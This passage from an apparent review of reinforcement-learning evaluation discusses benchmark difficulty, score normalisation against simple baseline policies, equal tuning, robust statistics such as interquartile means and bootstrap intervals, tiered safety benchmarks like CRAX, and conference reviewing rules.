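Designers can also measure difficulty by watching people attempt the tasks. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) did this for a set of turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. The player gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the designers aimed for games a person can finish in about 20 minutes. In the foundation's tests, people could solve every game, while the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March 2026.

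Automated checks screened out games that random play could beat. A game passed the first check if up to 50,000 random actions completed none of its levels. It passed the second if a million random actions completed no level after the first level. The first level of each game is a tutorial, and the foundation accepts that a random player will sometimes pass it.

These checks rule out only the weakest baseline, random play. A program that searches systematically can succeed where random play fails, so the scoring has to deal with such programs. *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that an early version with six games ranked programs by completed levels, used the number of actions only to break ties, and allowed up to 96,000 steps per game. The final version compares the number of actions with the number people needed, so a program that tries everything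 scores badly even if it eventually wins. Reasoning and computation between moves do not count as actions.

Human testing shows that a task is solvable, but not how long it will stay hard for machines. The two earlier versions of the ARC-AGI-3 test consisted of puzzles with coloured grids. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, the winning program in a 2020 contest on the first version solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles, and the best result in a 2024 contest on the same version was 53.5%.

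Training can also make a benchmark easier without any change to its tasks. The foundation believes this happened to both sets of puzzles. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 used the standard colour code, in which 3 means green, although nobody had given it the code. The foundation took this as strong evidence that the model had seen many such puzzles in training. The people who set the human standard did not have that practice, and more than 400 untrained participants tested the second version.

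## Which baselines and reporting rules would correct the record?

A few easy checks would have exposed most of the false records described so far. Researchers can run them before submitting a paper, and reviewers can ask for them. Comparisons with simple policies should come before the statistical checks, because there is little point in counting seeds on a task that a guessed policy solves.

### Where to put zero

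A good Freeway player gets about 30 points, while a simulated humanoid gets 5,000 for standing still, so an average of their raw scores would mean nothing. Researchers therefore rescale scores before averaging them:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{random}}{\text{reference} - \text{random}}.$$

The human-normalised score used for Atari uses a human player as the reference. Other studies use an expert policy or the highest possible score instead.

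On this scale SimPLe's 16.7 points on Freeway become 0.56, which sounds like more than half of human ability. Repeating a single action earns 21.0 points, however. Putting the zero at the best simple policy instead gives

$$\frac{\text{score} - \text{best simple policy}}{\text{reference} - \text{best simple policy}}.$$

| Freeway after 100,000 steps | Score | Zero at random play | Zero at one repeated action |
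|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 16.7 | 0.56 | −0.50 |
| Rainbow, retuned | 27.9 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| Human tester | 29.6 | 1 | 1 |

SimPLe's result drops below zero, while Rainbow's shrinks but stays above zero. The last column is approximate because the 21.0 comes from an older study with somewhat different scoring conditions.

Readers can make this correction without the raw scores. If the simple policy scores $\beta$ on the usual scale, a published score of $x$ becomes $(x-\beta)/(1-\beta)$. On Freeway, $\beta$ is 0.71.

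When the simple policy matches the reference, as on CartPole, the denominator is zero and the score is undefined. The task then leaves no room for improvement and should not count towards an average. When the simple policy scores just below the reference, the formula exaggerates small differences. With $\beta$ at 0.9, a gap of 0.05 between two methods becomes 0.5, and noise grows by the same factor. Raffin and colleagues avoided this by keeping random play at 0 and setting their open-loop sine-wave oscillators at 1, so any score below 1 means that a method did worse than the oscillators.

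The reference score needs the same scrutiny. On the scale Omi and colleagues used for offline learning, a score of 1 means only that the agent performed as well as whoever recorded the data, whether that performance was good or bad.

### A minimum set of baselines

Which simple policies are worth running depends on the task. The table lists a reasonable minimum for the kinds of task discussed so far.

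| Type of task | Baselines to run | What they would have exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Small control tasks | Random weight guessing, a linear policy | Episode counts on CartPole that guessing can match |
| Simulated robots | Standing still, a linear policy, open-loop oscillators | Humanoid "successes" that score less than standing still |
| Atari games | Random play, the best constant action, a memorised sequence | Learned Freeway scores below that of one repeated action |
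| Team games | Agents that see only the time step, agents without memory | StarCraft victories won without a view of the battle |
| Offline datasets | Behaviour cloning, cloning of the best episodes, training on wrong rewards | Expert scores on Hopper reached without the true reward |
| Language models | The starting model with a good prompt, random rewards, an agent that does nothing | Gains due to answer format, and a 38% pass rate for empty replies |

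Researchers should run these baselines on the same version of the task as the new method, with the same time limit and scoring rule.

A baseline is most informative if it differs from the new method in only one respect. For example, *A Reinforcement Learning Method to Navigate SMEFT Operator Space* (2026) trains an agent to find combinations of extra terms, called operators, that help a particle physics theory fit experimental data. It compares the agent with two baselines that have about the same computing budget. One draws whole combinations at random. The other builds them step by step, proposing each operator at random but using the agent's rule for accepting a step. The second baseline is the stricter test, because any advantage over it must come from what the agent learned and not from the acceptance rule.

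### Equal effort in tuning

Every method in a comparison, including the baselines, should get the same number of tuning attempts, and the paper should state that number. In Omi and colleagues' study of offline learning, tuning changed which methods performed better.

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect on a new benchmark for agents that have to respect safety limits. In one task, the agent pushes a block to a goal while avoiding hazards. With the shared default settings, a method called FOCOPS scored 50 and three rivals scored between 25 and 34. All three rivals scored above 80 when a setting that limits how far each update can move the policy was reduced from 0.3 to 0.1. FOCOPS doesn't use that setting, but changing one of its own raised its score to 71 in a longer test, so the order probably reverses once all four methods are tuned. The main results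 table uses the defaults and ranks FOCOPS first on this task.

Giving each method the same number of attempts is not perfectly fair, because a method with ten settings needs more attempts than a method with two. A paper can deal with this by plotting the best score found against the number of attempts, as Omi and colleagues do. Readers can then see which method is ahead after 10 attempts and which after 100.

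Final scores should come from new seeds, because settings chosen on a few seeds may work well only on those, as probably happened with random search on Walker2d. When Omi and colleagues repeated runs with new seeds, they also used the setting at the 95th percentile of the search instead of the best one, which is more likely to have scored well by luck.

### Does the policy need to see or remember?

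Researchers can test whether a task requires observations by training the same method again with the time step as the policy's only input. If the score hardly changes, the original score is no evidence that the policy reacts to its observations. A third run, with observations but no memory, tests whether the task requires memory.

Robotics researchers have long checked whether a task requires a policy to respond to what it observes. *Augmenting Reinforcement Learning with Behavior Primitives for Diverse Manipulation Tasks* (2021) trains a robot arm to combine ready-made skills. Its baseline is identical except that the part choosing the next skill sees only the time step. This baseline did not work on the more complex tasks, which suggests that the choice of skill there depends on the situation. The part that fills in the details of each skill kept its observations, so the test doesn't show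 whether those were necessary.

Disturbing a trained policy's sensors can show whether the policy relies on them, but only retraining without an input can show whether the task needs it. Raffin and colleagues added noise to a single sensor on each of their simulated robots, and the performance of policies trained with SAC deteriorated rapidly. SAC policies that had trained with the noise learned to ignore that sensor and did much better, so the task did not require the sensor even though the first policies relied on it.

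### What the statistics add

After a method beats the simple policies under equal conditions, researchers still need to estimate how much of its lead is noise. Agarwal and colleagues proposed three tools for doing this with only a few runs.

The *interquartile mean* drops the lowest and highest quarters of the normalised scores and averages the rest. Suppose eight runs score 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.8, 1.1 and 5. The mean is 1.0, which only two runs reached, while the interquartile mean averages the middle four scores to give 0.45. If the top score were 50 instead of 5, the mean would rise to 6.6 and the interquartile mean would stay the same. Such extreme scores do occur, as at least two Atari methods have normalised scores above 50 on the game James Bond. The median also ignores extreme scores, but it is noisier. In a simulated comparison on the 100,000-step benchmark, the median needed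 about 25 runs to reliably detect a 25% improvement and 100 runs to reliably detect a 10% improvement. The interquartile mean needed fewer runs in both cases.

A *bootstrap interval* shows how much the result might change if somebody repeated the experiment. A program randomly draws as many runs for each task as the study had, allowing repeats, and computes the interquartile mean of the sample. It repeats this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Agarwal and colleagues found these intervals reliable from about ten runs per task. With three runs they are too narrow, since three runs allow only ten different samples for each task.

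A *performance profile* shows all the scores at once. With *M* tasks and *N* runs on each, it plots the share of runs that score above $\tau$,

$$\hat F(\tau) = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[x_{m,n} > \tau],$$

where $x_{m,n}$ is the score of run *n* on task *m*, and the term in the sum is 1 if that score exceeds $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. In the example with eight runs, the profile at 0.5 is 3/8. If one method's curve lies above another's everywhere, it is better at every level of performance. If the curves cross, the choice depends on what one wants from an agent.

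Agarwal and colleagues applied these tools to published Atari results over 200 million frames. Munchausen-IQN had a higher reported median than Rainbow, but their intervals overlapped heavily. C51, widely regarded as a large improvement on DQN, overlapped with a version of DQN that used a newer optimiser. The profiles of IQN and Rainbow crossed, with IQN ahead at scores above twice the human level and behind at lower scores. The overlapping intervals show that the published numbers were too weak to support the claimed improvements, but they don't prove that the methods are equal. Agarwal and colleagues recommend computing an interval for the difference itself.

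They also estimated how likely one method is to beat another on a randomly chosen task. On the Procgen games, one method reported as an improvement over another had only a 40 to 50% chance of beating it.

The interquartile mean can hide the failures that matter most, because it drops the worst quarter of runs. When Ouerdane and colleagues tested standard algorithms on tasks with known solutions, some runs finished orders of magnitude further from the optimum than others. Those bad runs are the important ones for a robot that works near people, and a paper that leaves them out of its average should say why.

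### Precise scores on a trivial task

None of these tools can detect that a task is trivial. Suppose a new method scores 200 on CartPole in each of ten runs, and an older method averages 150. The bootstrap interval for the new method runs from 200 to 200, its profile stays at 100% up to the maximum score, and its estimated chance of beating the older method is close to 100%. More runs would only confirm this. Yet over 3% of linear networks with guessed weights solve the task, so the result is almost no evidence that the method is good.

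The calculations estimate whether the reported scores would recur. They show that a task is trivial only if the researcher includes the simple policy among the methods compared. Guessing 100 networks per run and keeping the best finds a solution in about 95% of runs. The interquartile mean of those runs would be at least 195, and the table would no longer show an advantage for the new method.

### Benchmarks with levels

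A benchmark that is hard today may be easy in two years. Tomilin and colleagues tried to plan for this in CRAX, released in June 2026, by giving each of its eight tasks three levels. Most existing methods should manage the first level, and the third should leave room for future methods. Only one quantity changes between levels. An agent earns reward for moving or reaching goals and incurs a cost whenever it breaks a safety rule. It counts as safe if its cost stays below 25 per episode.

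| Task | What changes | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider Lift | Legs that must stay off the ground | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Humanoid Height | Highest permitted centre of mass, in metres | 1.30 | 1.15 | 1.00 |
| Humanoid Velocity | Speed limit, relative to an unconstrained robot | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Reacher Reach | Hazards in the workspace | 4 | 7 | 10 |

The comparison includes plain PPO, which ignores costs and so serves as a simple baseline for safety. On Humanoid Height at Level 1, PPO stayed within the limit with a cost of 20.2 and had the highest reward of all eight methods. It also stayed within the limit on Walker Pathway, where a robot must step around hazards, and had the highest reward again at Level 2 of that task. A high score on these tasks is therefore no evidence that a method can handle safety limits. At Level 3, PPO broke the limit on every task, as the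 designers intended.

Some Level 3 tasks have the opposite problem. On Spider Lift, the five methods that stayed within the safety cost limit earned rewards between 0.0 and 0.1, while the other three earned more than 15 with safety costs above 100. None of the safe robots really walked, but the summary table still counts them as safe, which contributes to one method's perfect safety record on Levels 2 and 3. A robot that did nothing useful might score just as well, but the comparison includes no idle or random policy to check this.

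Levels that a designer numbers higher are not necessarily harder, either. On Reacher Reach, five of the seven safety methods earned more reward with seven hazards than with four, and three of those five stayed within the cost limit at both levels. PPO's reward was nearly the same at all three levels, so a change in the reward scale probably doesn't explain the increase. Running the baselines at every level would show where difficulty actually rises, as would the measures of difficulty discussed earlier if they become reliable enough.

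### When to harden or retire a task

A task should stop counting as evidence for new methods once a simple policy comes within the margin of error of the best published score, though researchers can still use it for teaching and debugging. If the simple policy relies on a shortcut with an identifiable cause, the maintainers can remove that cause. Sticky actions did this for memorised Atari games, and random starting positions did it for StarCraft battles. CRAX makes this easy because its cost limit is adjustable. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15, a value that Tomilin and colleagues also tested, would put PPO's cost of 20.2 on Humanoid Height above the limit.

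Researchers who make a task harder need to give it a new name or version number and rerun the baselines. Tomilin and colleagues made harder versions of several tasks from an older benchmark, Safety-Gymnasium, and warn that scores on the two versions are not comparable.

The rule for dropping tasks should depend on how simple policies perform, not on how the new method performs. Leaving out datasets that every method can solve, as Omi and colleagues did, removes ties without favouring any method. The choice of 26 games for the 100,000-step Atari benchmark was less neutral, because it depended on the scores of the methods being compared. Announcing the rule before the experiment would remove the temptation to choose tasks that favour the new method.

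### Expert knowledge and computing costs

Whether a simple baseline is a fair comparison depends on what the paper claims. If the claim is that a task requires a deep network, any simple policy that does well refutes it, even one with expert knowledge built in, such as the oscillators, which already encode the rhythm of walking. If the claim is that a method learns without prior knowledge, the fair baselines are those that have none, such as random guessing or a constant action. Raffin and colleagues add that general methods rely on expertise too, because somebody has to design the rewards and actions carefully enough for them to work. A paper can settle most questions of fairness by listing the prior knowledge built into each method and its setup.

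Computing time is a weaker reason to leave out baselines than to leave out extra seeds. On HalfCheetah, Raffin and colleagues trained the oscillators for a million steps in two minutes on an ordinary processor. A linear policy took five minutes and SAC took 80. Adding both baselines would increase the computing time of a SAC study by less than a tenth.

Running enough seeds takes a lot of compute. With typical variation between runs, *What Broke & Why* estimates that each method needs 16 runs to detect a five-point gain and 44 to detect a three-point gain, and a full ranking of several methods can take far more. Faster simulators shorten the runs. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their full evaluation, which took two weeks on one graphics processor, would have taken almost a year with Safety-Gymnasium. In their tests, the margin of error fell from about 90% of the average score with two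 seeds to 40% with three and 22% with five. On two tasks, though, three seeds happened to produce similar scores and gave a narrower margin than 20 did.

Researchers can also save each other computation by sharing their results. Agarwal and colleagues published every run, and Omi and colleagues released all their trained policies with the settings that produced them, so others can compare a new method with a well-tuned baseline without repeating the tuning. Anyone who still can't do enough runs can make a smaller claim.

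### What authors gain, and what reviewers now ask

A strong baseline makes a new method look worse, so authors who leave it out may have an easier time in review. Agarwal and colleagues named this incentive as a barrier to their own proposals, since rigorous evaluation usually leads to more modest claims. They suggested that conferences require rigorous evaluation.

The Reinforcement Learning Conference's review instructions (RLC, 2025) tell technical reviewers to look for missing baselines, competing methods run with default settings on tasks those settings were never meant for, and papers that tune only the new method. The instructions describe claims to the state of the art as "Rarely informative. Rarely true." They also tell reviewers to ask why a paper uses the interquartile mean.

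The same document asks reviewers not to complain that the environments are too simple. Mountain Car is simple, but so is Atari, and authors should explain why they used each task and what they learned from it. This protects small, careful experiments from reviewers who want more complex tasks, but it could also discourage a justified objection to a record on CartPole. A reviewer can still follow the rule by pointing out the missing baseline and asking what a score of 200 shows when a guessed linear policy gets the same score.

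NeurIPS (2026) instructs reviewers in its separate track for benchmarks and datasets to assess whether papers deal adequately with saturation and overfitting. It also asks them whether a paper that introduces a dataset, a category that includes reinforcement-learning environments, explains which claims the dataset can support. These rules apply to people who build or study benchmarks, but someone who tests a new algorithm on an old, easy task would normally submit to the main track. NeurIPS also has a checklist for authors, but it tells reviewers that answering "no" to some of the questions is typically not a reason for rejection.

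Rewards for checking other people's results are also growing. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* gives a certification to papers that reproduce published work and add something substantial, such as further baselines. Its editors can nominate these papers for a reproducibility programme at NeurIPS. The NeurIPS main track also accepts papers whose main contribution is explaining a negative result, but the bar for significance and originality is high. A paper showing that a known method does worse than random guessing would therefore have to offer a more general insight.

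*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) first reported three seeds per method. In an appendix, the researchers raised the number to nine, dropped the two best and two worst at each stage, and added bootstrap intervals, following Agarwal and colleagues. They shortened the runs in most environments to make the extra seeds feasible. They acknowledge that some of the method's advantages are not statistically significant, which is a more modest but more reliable claim than three seeds would have allowed.

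Jordan and colleagues surveyed papers from 2022. Repeating their survey on papers from 2026, and also counting how many include a simple policy, would show how common these habits have become, which review rules and single papers can't show.
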